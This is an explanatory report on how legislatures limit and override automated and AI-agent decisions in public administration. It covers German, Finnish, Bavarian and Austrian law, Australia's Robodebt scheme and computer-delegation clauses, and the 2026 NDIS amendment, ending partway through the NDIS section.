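# Limited legal mandates and citizen override for government AI agents

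## What a mandate, an override and scope creep are

Public authorities in many countries use software to decide who receives a benefit, how much tax a person owes, or how many hours of home care an older person gets. Some governments now plan to hand whole services to AI agents, from the first enquiry to the payment. A legislature can constrain these systems by authorising them only for tasks it defines, and by giving the person affected, an official or a court the power to set their decisions aside.

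### An invented claim

In an invented case, a tenant named Ana Reyes applies for a rent supplement. Under the statute, the Director of Housing pays the supplement to tenants who earn less than 2,000 a month, and may waive that limit in special circumstances. Software fetches Ana's income from the tax office, finds 2,150 for the month, and sends her a refusal without any official looking at the file. The extra 150 was back pay her employer owed her from the year before.

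The refusal is an automated decision, meaning an official decision that software makes or that its output determines. The software may follow written rules or have learned from data. The term also applies when an official signs the letter but has no real freedom to depart from the figure on the screen. Now suppose the software also writes to Ana's employer for a pay slip, sets her a deadline, closes the file when the deadline passes and starts to recover last year's payments. It is then a government AI agent, meaning software that carries out a sequence of steps towards a goal for a public body, including acts with legal or practical effect on people.

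Applying the income limit is arithmetic once somebody has defined income. The waiver gives the Director discretion, which is legal room to choose between outcomes or to weigh circumstances. Nothing in the tax record determines whether Ana's back pay is a special circumstance.

### Why the software needs legal authority

The software's mandate determines whether it may refuse Ana at all. A mandate is the legal authority that sets which tasks a system may perform, on whom, with which data and for what purpose. It rests on a principle older than computers, that a public body may do only what the law authorises, whereas a private person may do whatever the law does not forbid. In the United States, Congress creates federal agencies and may enumerate their powers, duties and functions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch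 Agencies* (2018).

The rent statute names the Director, not a program. The agency could argue that the program is merely the Director's tool, like a calculator. That argument is fairly strong for adding up income but weak for the waiver, because weighing circumstances is exactly the task the legislature gave to a person. A legislature can settle the matter with a computer-delegation clause, which lets a computer program make decisions the statute gives to an official. A careful clause would let the program apply the income limit but leave the waiver with the Director, while a careless one would let the program make any decision under the Act.

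### Who can override, and what the override reaches

A citizen override is a step Ana can take herself to remove the decision from the machine or have it replaced, such as demanding that a person handle her claim or filing an appeal. An official override is a public employee's power to replace the system's output with their own decision, as when a caseworker notices the back pay and grants the supplement.

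Courts and tribunals can override a refusal in two ways. In merits review, a body reconsiders the claim and can substitute a better decision, so Ana may get the money. In judicial review, a court examines only whether the refusal was lawful. If it was not, the court usually annuls it and sends the claim back to the agency, which may well run the same software again.

These powers depend on each other. A court can only rule on a case that somebody like Ana brings. An agency can give caseworkers the power to override the system on paper without giving them the time, information and permission to disagree that they need to use it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that human-oversight rules also shift responsibility from agency leaders and vendors to front-line staff. After a wrongful arrest that involved facial recognition, Detroit's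 police chief blamed sloppy investigative work and insisted that the technology had not failed.

An override can also apply to either a single decision or the whole system. Replacing one decision gets Ana paid but leaves the program running for every other tenant with back pay. Stopping the system, or correcting the rule inside it, helps those tenants too, but requires someone with authority over the agency, such as a minister, the legislature or a court that finds the legal basis missing. An agency can therefore lose many appeals without ever fixing the fault that causes them.

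### Five routes of scope creep

Scope creep is the growth of a system's role beyond its original authority. The rent program could follow any of five routes:

- New purposes. The agency uses the income checks to pick tenants for fraud investigations.
- New data. Programmers connect the program to bank records as well as tax records.
- New people or agencies. The student-grants office borrows the program for its own applicants.
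- From advising to deciding. Caseworkers who used to study the program's recommendation now just forward it.
- From fixed rules to discretion. The program starts to score "special circumstances" and to grant or refuse waivers.

An agency can take any of these steps without a new statute, and sometimes the only visible change is a software update. For this reason, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a legal test of when updating a system amounts to amending the rule it applies. If it does, the agency must go through a new procedure.

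Growth is also hard to reverse. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government in three stages. Institutions first set safeguards, then adopt AI-assisted procedures under pressure to modernise, and then pass both to a successor, who may be autocratic. One result is that even later democratic governments may inherit workflows they cannot easily undo, so a temporary push for efficiency can lead to permanent expansion.

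### The case for narrow mandates and outside complaint

Political scientists developed much of the theory for human bureaucracies, long before AI. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguished two ways a legislature can watch its agencies, and *Police Patrols & Fire Alarms in the NAAEC* (Raustiala, 2004) clearly defines both. In a "police patrol", a central authority searches for problems through hearings, audits and inspections, and bears the burden of the search. In a "fire alarm", private people with a stake in the matter report the problem and bear most of the burden. The legislature saves effort and draws on what those people know. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) points out that the prospect of an alarm may also deter officials from straying.

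A citizen override combines a fire alarm with a remedy. Raustiala stresses that the distinction between fire alarms and police patrols concerns only where the information comes from, and that the response can vary independently. A complaints line that produces no new decision would pass Ana's information to the agency but leave her refusal in place, whereas an appeal can both inform the agency and overturn the refusal.

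The argument for narrow mandates comes from economics. *The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1994) observed that public agencies typically have many goals with unclear weights, and that some of these goals cannot be measured. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) modelled how this affects officials who work hard partly to build a reputation. Outsiders infer an official's ability from results, but results reveal less about ability when the agency pursues several missions, so the reward for effort shrinks. The problem is worse with "fuzzy" missions, where outsiders are unsure which goals the agency is pursuing. Agencies with several missions therefore receive less autonomy.

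A program has no career, so the model applies to it only through the officials who commission, configure and supervise it. These officials are easier to judge when the program has one task, because an auditor can check whether tenants below the limit got paid. The mandate also helps Ana if she complains, because she can compare what the program did with a short list of what it may do. A program confined to one agency is likely to have fewer overseers competing for control. Clinton et al. (2014) found that when more congressional committees monitor an agency, Congress has less influence than the president over its policy.

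But alarms fail in known ways. Cameron and Gordon recount an argument by the economist Canice Prendergast that clients complain when an agency wrongly denies a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. Appeals will therefore reveal only the wrongful denials. Cameron and Gordon also describe a "boy who cried wolf" problem, in which an overseer learns to ignore a party that sounds the alarm too often. Alarms also depend on someone paying attention. American state agencies run many of the benefit systems in question, but Seifter (2018) found that they are, on the whole, less transparent than federal ones and that watchdog groups and the press follow them less closely.

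Pressure from complaints can also change behaviour for the worse. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) examines the Los Angeles police, whose formal oversight rose in 1998 and fell in late 2002. The ratio of arrests to crimes dropped by 40% when accountability to the public increased, and returned to its original level when accountability decreased. Officers had avoided work that might bring a complaint. A benefits agency might similarly loosen a program's thresholds until the appeals stop, regardless of what the statute requires.

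### What narrowness costs

The first drawback is rigidity. If more tenants move to irregular work, a monthly income limit works less well, but an agency that sees the problem still has to wait for the legislature. Procedure can be very slow. Caputo gives the example of the American air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took regulators three years and 700,000 public comments. Amending a software mandate should usually be simpler than changing a contested scientific rule, but the example shows how much delay legal safeguards can add.

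Narrow mandates also leave gaps between them. The employer's record of Ana's back pay may be in a pension agency's database that the rent program has no authority to read. If each system stays within its limits, Ana has to carry the paper from one office to the other.

A limited mandate can also harm people for whom the software would have worked. If the mandate lets the program register claims but not grant them, a tenant with a simple claim and an income far below the limit waits weeks for an official when she could have had her money the same day. She is unlikely to complain about automation that never reached her, so fire alarms, which depend on complaints, almost never reveal this harm.

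Peterson warns that the clear criteria and good records that let a court check a system also let a hostile successor learn exactly what passes review and revise each action until it does. In his model, once safeguards have deterred blatant violations, more auditing combined with more standardisation can raise the risk. He does not conclude that governments should give up either. How often real governments meet the model's conditions remains an open question.

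### How agents differ from earlier systems

A mandate can control different things in different kinds of software. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort systems into five types, based on technical differences that change the consequences for public values such as accountability and procedural justice.

| Type | How it reaches an output | Example given by Rystrøm and colleagues |
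|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | Applies rules that people wrote in code | Benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California |
| Glass-box | Applies rules learned from data that experts can inspect | A tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that scores families from 1 to 20 for risk of child abuse or neglect |
| Black-box | Applies learned rules that even experts cannot meaningfully inspect | Amazon's abandoned CV screener, which penalised applications that alluded to women's colleges or sports |
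| General-purpose | Adapts a model trained for broad use, often by an outside company | New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips |
| Agentic | Pursues a goal through repeated steps of reasoning and action | Estonia's Bürokratt, which developers are extending from a chatbot into a coordinator of agencies' systems |

Hand-coded rules are the easiest to hold to a mandate, since a lawyer can compare the code with the statute. But the failures of the American eligibility platforms typically came from rules that programmers had coded incorrectly. Even a correctly coded rule can discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a rule that declines benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave. A mandate for fixed rules therefore does not remove the need for an override. With an opaque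 scoring system, appealing is difficult because the applicant can get only an approximate explanation of her score.

Overseers of earlier systems check whether one output was correct, but overseers of an agent must check whether a whole course of action stayed within bounds. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that this requires monitoring and intervention while the system runs. In Ana's case, the agent contacted her employer, set a deadline, closed the file and began to recover money. Ana can probably appeal the closure, but by then her employer knows that she has applied for a benefit, and no tribunal can undo that. Agents are also attractive because they can work across the separate databases and offices of government, which narrow mandates prevent.

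Agents have held public powers only briefly, although the United Arab Emirates now plans to use them across government. Most of the evidence on mandates and overrides concerns hand-coded and scoring systems. Applying it to agents requires care, because Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 papers on AI in public administration and found that many draw broader conclusions than the systems they studied can support.

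### The administrative-law argument for limited delegation

Legislatures have long delegated power to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses that history to ask when AI systems should help govern AI. An expert agency has information that its overseers lack, and its preferences may drift away from theirs. The same reasoning applies to a benefits office that relies on an AI system, because the office is then the overseer and faces the same two problems.

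American administrative law responds partly by limiting the power that Congress delegates. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major significance. Caputo suggests that some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, should stay with humans or under close human direction. The law also uses procedure where overseers cannot judge the substance of a decision. Agencies must consider the whole record and give their true reasons, not a justification written afterwards. People affected by a decision get notice and a chance to respond. In the rent supplement case, these rules would limit the program to applying the income limit, require it to state the figure it used and the source, and let Ana respond before the refusal takes effect.

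The analogy has weak points, and Caputo presents it as preliminary. The limit on delegation is looser in practice than it sounds. Caputo's 2026 article notes that the Supreme Court recently declined to revive a stricter doctrine. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation may not reflect what produced its output, so the duty to give true reasons is harder to enforce against a model than against an agency. Caputo hopes that interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models, could eventually give overseers better evidence of real reasons than they get from human officials. An agency writing to Ana cannot rely on that research yet.

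His later article also shifts some of the checking from single decisions to whole systems. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact", and courts cannot examine every output. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system's purpose, testing and versions, and that judges defer to agencies that audit their systems against set standards. One audit can then cover thousands of decisions. This makes sense for the second level of override, where the question is whether to stop the system, but it helps much less at the first. A program can pass its audit with a 2% error rate, and the tenants whose cases it gets wrong still need somebody who can review their files and change the decision.

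## German and Finnish laws that confine automation to fixed rules

Germany and Finland let software decide individual cases alone only where fixed rules settle the outcome, in order to prevent some wrong decisions. Both also give affected people ways to reach an official. Germany is loosening its limit. Bavaria has allowed AI in discretionary decisions, and the federal government and the states have agreed to make automation lawful unless a statute forbids it.

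### The conditions in section 35a

According to Ludwigs and Velling, a law to modernise tax procedure added section 35a to Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act on 1 January 2017. Under this section, as given in Lexmea's online copy of the Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), an authority may issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits this and the matter involves neither discretion nor room for judgment.

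An administrative act is an authority's binding ruling on an individual case, such as a benefit refusal or a building permit. Internal work leading up to the ruling is not an administrative act. Section 35a also covers only acts issued "entirely" by automated means. It does not apply when an official reviews and signs a draft, because the official has taken part in the decision.

Under the section, a separate provision must permit automation in each field. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which covers broadcasting fees, is a typical example. It lets the regional broadcaster issue fee notices automatically and repeats the condition that no discretion or room for judgment may exist. The permission can come from a regulation as well as a statute, so parliament does not necessarily vote on each new use.

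The bar on discretion covers two things that German lawyers keep apart. *Ermessen* is the freedom to choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, which a statute usually signals with the word "may". *Beurteilungsspielraum*, or room for judgment, is the freedom to judge whether those conditions are met. An examiner who marks an essay has it, because courts check the mark only for certain errors. Many vague legal terms leave no such room, since courts review their application in full. A statute that grants a payment in cases of "undue hardship" can therefore count as a fixed rule in law, although a programmer could not code "hardship" without inventing part of its meaning.

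In the invented rent case, Section 35a would allow a legal provision that lets the program approve tenants below the income limit. A person would have to decide any refusal, including Ana's, because the Director may waive the limit and every refusal includes a decision not to waive it.

The wording does not exclude machine learning, since "automatic means" covers learned models as well as hand-coded rules. Whether automation is allowed depends on the kind of decision. Australian statutes, by contrast, have let programs make some decisions that involve discretion.

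Even a fixed rule can go wrong when a relevant fact never reaches the program. A bill before the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, the parliament of a southern German state, copied section 35a and added a duty for authorities that use automatic means. They must consider facts that a person reports and that matter to the individual case, if the automatic procedure would not have found them. The back pay Ana describes in her letter would be such a fact. The duty can help her only if she has somewhere to send the letter and someone reads it before the refusal goes out.

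### A tax return that can ask for an official

German tax law has its own rules on automation, which Guckelberger (2024) discusses alongside section 35a in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code allows a fully automated tax assessment unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. Section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code sets the same test for social benefits. Guckelberger, a law professor, describes both areas of law as particularly suited to automation.

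Under section 150(7) of Germany's Fiscal Code, if a tax return could lead to a fully automated assessment, the form must include a section or data field for information that the taxpayer thinks calls for an official. Under section 155(4), an entry in that field counts as a reason for an official to handle the case. For example, a teacher who deducts the cost of a room she uses partly for work can explain the arrangement there, and an official should then handle her return.

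This citizen override takes effect before the decision. The taxpayer can use it without showing that the software has made a mistake or waiting for a wrong bill to contest. She can still object free of charge within a month of receiving the assessment, and go to the tax court if the objection fails. But an early explanation is easier for both sides than a dispute about money the office has already demanded.

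The field guarantees an official's attention, but the official may read the teacher's explanation and still accept the figure the program would have produced. The legal text also doesn't show how much the field protects people in practice, which depends on how many taxpayers use it and how often officials then depart from the automatic result.

A taxpayer also has to recognise that her case is unusual. Somebody who does not know that a foreign pension needs special treatment will leave the field empty, and the return will go through. Taxpayers also have no reason to flag errors in their own favour, the same gap that Prendergast identified in complaints about benefits. To catch these errors, the tax authorities use risk filters, which select returns for an official to check. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code requires that the filters send officials a sufficient random sample of cases and that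 officials can also select cases themselves.

Plans to simplify the return could weaken the override. In December 2025 the federal government and the states agreed on a reform programme, the *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda*, which provides for more pre-filled and automated returns in simple cases and simpler taxation of pensioners. A pensioner who only has to confirm a finished return may never look for the override field. An override before the decision works best when the procedure makes people stop and consider their own case, and pre-filled forms are meant to remove that effort.

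### A complaint against AI in Schleswig-Holstein

In the northern German state of Schleswig-Holstein, the *IT-Einsatz-Gesetz* of 2022 regulates data-driven information technology, including learned models, in public administration. The Act grades systems by how independently they work, from assistance to autonomous decisions. It also provides an override after the decision, by letting an affected person file a special complaint, the *KI-Rüge* ("AI objection"), to have a human review what the system decided.

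The complaint suits people who could not have predicted the problem. A tenant who sees the wrong income in a refusal can complain about that error, whereas people using the tax field have to guess in advance where a program will fail. But the tenant has to know that AI was involved before she can think to complain about it. The refusal also stands during the review unless another rule suspends it.

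### Finland's requirement that people write the rules

Finland limits both which matters agencies may automate and what kind of software they may use. Its agencies automated decisions for years under general procedural law. In 2019 the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, who supervises the legality of official conduct, criticised the tax administration for doing so without a sufficient legal basis. Parliament responded with sections 53e to 53g of the Administrative Procedure Act, which took effect on 1 May 2023.

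Section 53e allows an automatic decision if the matter contains nothing that the authority has judged in advance to need case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The second option makes the Finnish rule more flexible than section 35a. A caseworker could decide that Ana's back pay is a special circumstance, record that finding, and leave the program to calculate the supplement and issue the decision.

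The program must apply processing rules that people have drawn up beforehand on the basis of the law, so a learned model cannot make the decision. A model trained on past rent cases applies patterns derived from data, and no official wrote them down or checked them against the statute in advance. The Finnish constitution requires public power to rest on law and makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their acts, which is hard to enforce when nobody drafted the rule that was applied.

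The exclusion restricts who may adopt a rule, but not where the idea for it comes from. Analysts could use machine learning to discover that tenants with a certain income pattern almost always qualify. If officials then wrote that pattern into the processing rules and could justify it under the statute, the program would be applying a human rule. Finland's approach therefore loses less accuracy than it may seem to, at least where a model's useful findings are simple enough to write down. Where the accuracy comes from thousands of small correlations, the agency has to give it up.

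Under section 53f, an authority may decide automatically only if the person concerned can request a free review of the whole decision. The request goes to the administration before any court, and the reviewing authority can replace the decision, which makes the process close to merits review. The review requirement does not apply if the decision grants what the person asked for and affects nobody else. Section 53g requires the authority to tell the recipient that the decision was automatic, whereas a recipient in Schleswig-Holstein has to guess.

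A companion chapter of Finland's Information Management Act requires the authority to document the decision system's processing rules, control their quality and make a formal decision before putting the system into use. These checks matter because programmers can still miscode a rule written by people, as they did for the American benefit platforms.

### Who decides that a matter leaves no discretion

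Under all of these laws, someone must decide which matters require judgment. In Finland the authority makes that assessment itself, in advance. In German tax law, as Guckelberger notes, the administration decides at its own discretion whether to automate fully. The body that decides what to automate therefore also saves staff time by automating more.

A wrong classification is also hard for outsiders to detect. Suppose the housing agency programs a fixed rule that "income" means whatever the tax office recorded for the month. If the statute left open whether back pay counts, the agency has settled a legal question for every tenant at once, but each tenant sees only her own refusal. A Finnish tenant can at least contest the result for free and learn that a program produced it, but neither step corrects the rule for other tenants unless the authority chooses to change it.

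Agencies can get around the limit more easily by automating preparatory work. Section 35a covers only the ruling itself, and the Finnish sections cover only the act of deciding. A learned model that scores tenants for fraud risk and sends the high scorers to an investigator makes no decision in this legal sense, but it can determine who gets the rent money the next day and who waits three months. German tax law at least regulates its risk filters by statute, but it also forbids publishing details that could endanger the uniform and lawful collection of taxes, so taxpayers cannot easily challenge the filters because they are not allowed to examine them.

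An agency can also avoid section 35a, including its ban on discretion, by having an official approve each decision. The decision is then no longer fully automated, even if the caseworker has forty seconds per file and approves nearly every draft. The law would forbid a program from refusing Ana on its own but tolerate an official forwarding the program's refusals unread. This is the strongest objection from those who think the German rule is easy to avoid. Green's criticism of human oversight also applies, since the official who signed takes the blame.

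Section 35a is also a default that binds agencies but not the legislature. The Administrative Procedure Act yields to more specific federal statutes, so a later law on a single benefit can authorise automated discretionary decisions without amending section 35a.

### Legislators widen the permissions

In May 2026 Florian Herrmann, the head of Bavaria's state chancellery, announced a draft law that would let AI take discretionary decisions, as Deutschlandfunk's *Bayern* (2026) reported. The government sent the bill to parliament in July. The Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (2026) would add a sentence to the state's procedure act that would permit fully automatic procedures and the use of AI, subject to other legal requirements. Another new sentence would let an authority issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means. Neither sentence contains the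 two conditions of section 35a.

The parliament has since passed the bill with the votes of the two governing parties, according to Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?*. Until then, an official had to decide every case where the law left a choice. The government named simple building permits, event approvals and vehicle registrations as examples, but has not settled where or when authorities will use the new power. Johannes Becher, a Green member of the parliament, called it a blank cheque.

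The explanatory notes to the bill point out that the Bavarian Digital Act still requires authorities to check fully automatic systems regularly for suitability, objectivity and economy, and to secure AI with appropriate controls and legal protection. An authority may enforce a fully automated decision immediately only if a statute allows it. These rules govern how an agency runs a system, whereas section 35a determines which decisions it may hand over. The change also affects decisions under federal law, because German states carry out most federal law and generally do so under their own procedure acts.

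The federal level is moving in the same direction more slowly. The *Föderale Modernisierungsagenda* commits the federal and state governments to revising their administrative procedure acts by the end of 2027 so that authorities can use AI more easily. It names section 35a and calls for the federal government to permit automation unless a statute forbids it. An agency that wants to automate a new benefit must now find or obtain a legal provision allowing it, whereas under the new principle an opponent would have to obtain a ban. The commitment leaves open whether the separate bar on automating discretionary decisions would remain.

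The Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), a progress report from June, announces a bill to develop the Administrative Procedure Act. The government aims to put the bill to the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. The report links it to deemed approvals, where a permit counts as granted once a deadline passes, and to other measures from the agenda. A new section 35a could be among these measures or follow later.

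In June 2026 the Bundestag passed the *Bundeserprobungsgesetz*, which lets federal authorities temporarily deviate from federal law to test new technologies and procedures, even where the statute in question has no clause for trials. *Im Namen der Innovation, ohne demokratische Kontrolle*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org, criticises the Act because authorities need neither evaluate their trials scientifically nor document them for the public. Sabine Fuhrmann, vice-president of the federal bar association, finds it hard to reconcile an authority's power to approve such deviations with the separation of powers. How far trials could loosen the limits on automated decisions will depend on what the authorities approve, but a mandate that the executive can suspend, even temporarily, protects less than one that only parliament can change.

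### Whether software can exercise discretion

One argument against the German limit is that it treats all discretion alike. A town that has approved every street party of a certain size for ten years still exercises discretion each time, because the statute provides that it "may" approve them. Section 35a would prevent a program from making these decisions even where internal guidelines already lead to the same answer in every standard case. Bavaria's government expects AI to decide such matters faster and more consistently.

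Herrmann goes much further in BNT's *Алгоритми вместо социални работници*, a Bulgarian translation of a report by the Bavarian broadcaster BR. He says people's discretionary decisions are often estimates of probability, such as the risk that an offender will reoffend or that a child is in danger. He adds that human judgment is fallible too, and that the technology must document the criteria behind its conclusion.

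Mario Martini, a law professor at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, replies in the same report that child-protection law requires weighing conflicting interests, which involves more than calculating probabilities. His argument is the stronger one. Even if a model correctly estimates a 20% risk of harm if a child stays at home, the authority still has to decide whether that risk justifies taking the child from her parents, and data about earlier families can't answer that question. Anyone who sets a threshold in advance exercises the authority's discretion for every family at once.

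Detlef Rüsch, who works in child protection in the Bavarian town of Freising, once thought that a child should leave the family. The colleague who had visited the home with him disagreed because the bond between parents and child was so strong. Their head of department sided with her, and Rüsch now believes she was right. His office always decides such cases in teams of two or three. One remembered case proves little about accuracy, but it illustrates what a second person contributes. Software might give the team a further opinion, and section 35a would not prevent that.

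Legislators who want to automate street party approvals can change "may" to "must" for events that meet stated conditions, so that the decision follows a fixed rule. This is narrower than lifting the bar on automating discretionary decisions, and it takes longer, but parliament has to state the conditions publicly.

### The remedy that remains when the bar goes

Herrmann responds to the risk of error by pointing out that people can challenge an AI decision in court. This remedy is weaker for discretionary decisions. If a German court finds that a claimant meets fixed conditions for a payment, it can order the authority to pay. If the authority has discretion, the court checks only whether the authority stayed within its legal limits and used its discretion for the statute's purpose. A claimant who wins then usually goes back to the authority, which may use the same software to decide again.

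The administrative objection, or *Widerspruch*, fills that gap because the reviewing authority can also consider whether the decision was sensible. Abendzeitung's *Richter KI* explains that Bavarian law largely excludes objections, so going to court would be the only recourse against an AI decision. The working group of lawyers in the governing CSU has proposed allowing objections to all automated administrative acts, so that a person reviews the case before anyone has to sue. Germany's federal and state governments plan to limit objections from the end of 2027 to cases where a statute expressly provides for them. Their agenda would also let authorities automate by default. If both parts become law, citizens will generally lose the right to have a second official review an automated decision.

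Austria has combined wide automation with a much stronger override. OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 the lower house passed an amendment to the general procedure act that allows fully automated written decisions. Authorities must label these decisions, and a recipient can object within two weeks, after which a human decides the case again. According to Heute's *KI statt Beamte*, the objection needs no reasons and cancels the automated decision retroactively. Heute also cites a report by the technology site heise that the law extends to matters involving discretion.

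Under this model, Ana would not have to prove that her back pay is a special circumstance before a person looks at her case. One letter would cancel the refusal. She would still have to open her post and object within two weeks, which is hardest for people who are ill, have moved or read German poorly. The same amendment allows benefits to be granted without an application, and recipients may not notice if a program has left something out. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens criticised the law for offering no protection other than the objection.

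## Australian computer-delegation clauses from Robodebt to the 2026 disability law

Under German and Finnish law, whether a decision can be automated depends first on whether any part of it calls for judgment. The Australian Parliament has usually instead let computers make decisions assigned to an official, and in some Acts these computer-delegation clauses cover every decision the official can make. These clauses attracted little public attention until a scheme to recover welfare debts collapsed in 2019.

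### How Robodebt turned averages into debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019. Software compared the earnings people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency, with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Centrelink calculated benefits by the fortnight, but the tax data usually contained only a total for the year, so the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

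A student could have earned $26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost his job and claimed a benefit for the second half, correctly telling Centrelink that he was earning nothing. The software would have divided $26,000 by 26 fortnights and assumed he earned $1,000 in each, including the thirteen when he had no work. On those figures, he had been overpaid and owed the excess back.

Officials used to investigate such mismatches themselves, asking the employer if necessary. Under Robodebt the student had to explain the gap, often with payslips several years old. If he did not reply or could not find them, the agency kept the averaged figure and began to recover the debt. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof.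 Recipients could not see how the agency had calculated the debt, so they had no practical way to challenge it.

Robodebt lacked legal authority because social security law made each payment depend on the person's income in that period. Average income doesn't establish what someone earned in a particular fortnight, and the government could demand money back only if it had overpaid. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation. The government conceded the point in November 2019, after a recipient, Deanna Amato, took her debt to the Federal Court. In a UTS (2026) article, Santow and Sacher write that the scheme affected half a million people and that putting things right cost taxpayers about $2 billion.

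Some recipients had won much earlier, from 2017, when tribunal members conducting merits review set aside debts on the ground that averaging did not prove them. An appeal would have risked a public ruling, and the department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so later recipients could not cite them. Each decision cancelled only the debt under review, and the software kept producing others for more than two years.

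### What the clause does

A computer-delegation clause lets a program make decisions and typically treats them as the official's own, so the usual duties and rights of appeal apply to them.

Without a computer-delegation clause, an Australian court may find that nobody made a decision. In 2018 the Federal Court considered a tax office letter, produced from a computer template, that appeared to cancel most of the interest on a man's tax debt. The majority held that the letter was not a decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the man could not hold the tax office to it. People who receive an automated grant could face the same problem if no clause covers it.

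Since 2001, Australian social security law has let the head of the responsible department use computer programs for any purpose for which that person may make decisions, so Robodebt did not fail because such a clause was missing. The clause established who could decide, but it did not make average income evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A program used under such a clause must comply with the rest of the statute, as an official must, and someone has to check that it does.

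Parliament had enacted 46 such provisions by 2024, according to an Attorney-General's Department count cited by Brennan and colleagues. They describe the provisions as ad hoc and say many have no safeguards. They want the government to audit all 46 against the checklist in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide to automated decisions, and to explain for each new clause why automation suits that Act.

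The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, had raised the same concern in its final report of July 2023. In recommendation 17.1, it called on the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that people affected should have a clear path to review, departmental websites should explain in plain language how each automated process works, and agencies should open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. In recommendation 17.2, it called on the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical quality, fairness, bias and ease of use.

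The two recommendations cover different failures. A clear path to review helps the student with the false debt if he uses it. An auditor with access to the business rules could have found the division by 26 without waiting for a complaint, and reported it as a fault in every debt. The government accepted both recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023.

### When the law changes and the program does not

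The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or fail to meet other requirements of their benefit. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations runs it, and software applies many of the penalties. In 2022 Parliament changed the rules so that officials could consider the circumstances and decide not to cancel a person's payment. The software kept cancelling payments as before.

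In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, found that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The report's subtitle, "when the law is changed but the system isn't", describes the fault. Brennan and colleagues add that this year's federal budget lists the framework as an "unquantifiable liability" because the government cannot yet estimate what it may owe.

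The program went outside the law on the day the amendment took effect, because its mandate shrank while it kept running unchanged. This differs from the five routes of scope creep, in which a system grows beyond a fixed mandate. Since the program hadn't changed, nobody had to approve a purchase, sign a data-sharing agreement or install an update, any of which might have prompted a legal check.

A narrower statute binds officials, but it doesn't change what a program does until somebody translates the new wording into a specification, a developer changes the code and the agency releases the new version. If the amendment adds discretion, the agency also has to make the program stop where a person should take over, and give that person time to decide. A department can easily leave these changes to the next software release, while payments stop in the meantime.

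The jobseeker would struggle to notice the change, because a cancellation notice looks the same before and after the amendment and few people who have just lost their income will compare the statute with its previous version. A court can hold the cancellation invalid years later, but the jobseeker needs the money for that month's rent.

Caputo's proposal to start a legal procedure whenever a model update amounts to a rule change would have missed this case, because nobody updated anything. Legislators would also need a trigger for changes to the law. An amending Act could suspend the authority to automate the affected decisions until a named official certifies that the program follows the new text. Much of the suspension's value is that the delay would inconvenience the department rather than the jobseeker.

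### A mandate for the disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support, such as personal care and equipment, for people with permanent and significant disability. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament. In May the government introduced a bill mainly to slow the growth of the scheme's costs and reduce fraud, and one part of the bill dealt with automation.

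The House of Representatives amended the bill on 1 July, and the government moved more amendments in the Senate on 18 August. The Federal Register of Legislation's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) lists it as Act No. 66 of 2026, in force and dated 20 August. None of the Senate amendments summarised in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation, so the automation provisions appear to have become law as the House left them. The Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that version clause by clause. The responsible minister circulated the memorandum, so it gives the government's interpretation, and a court may reach a different one.

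Section 59B lets the chief executive of the National Disability Insurance Agency arrange in writing for computer programs to take "administrative action" under listed sections of the Act. The term covers final decisions, parts of decisions, notices, refusals to act, and anything else connected with using a power. It would therefore cover many of the steps a government AI agent would take in handling a claim. The memorandum describes no limit on the kind of software, whereas Finland excludes learned models.

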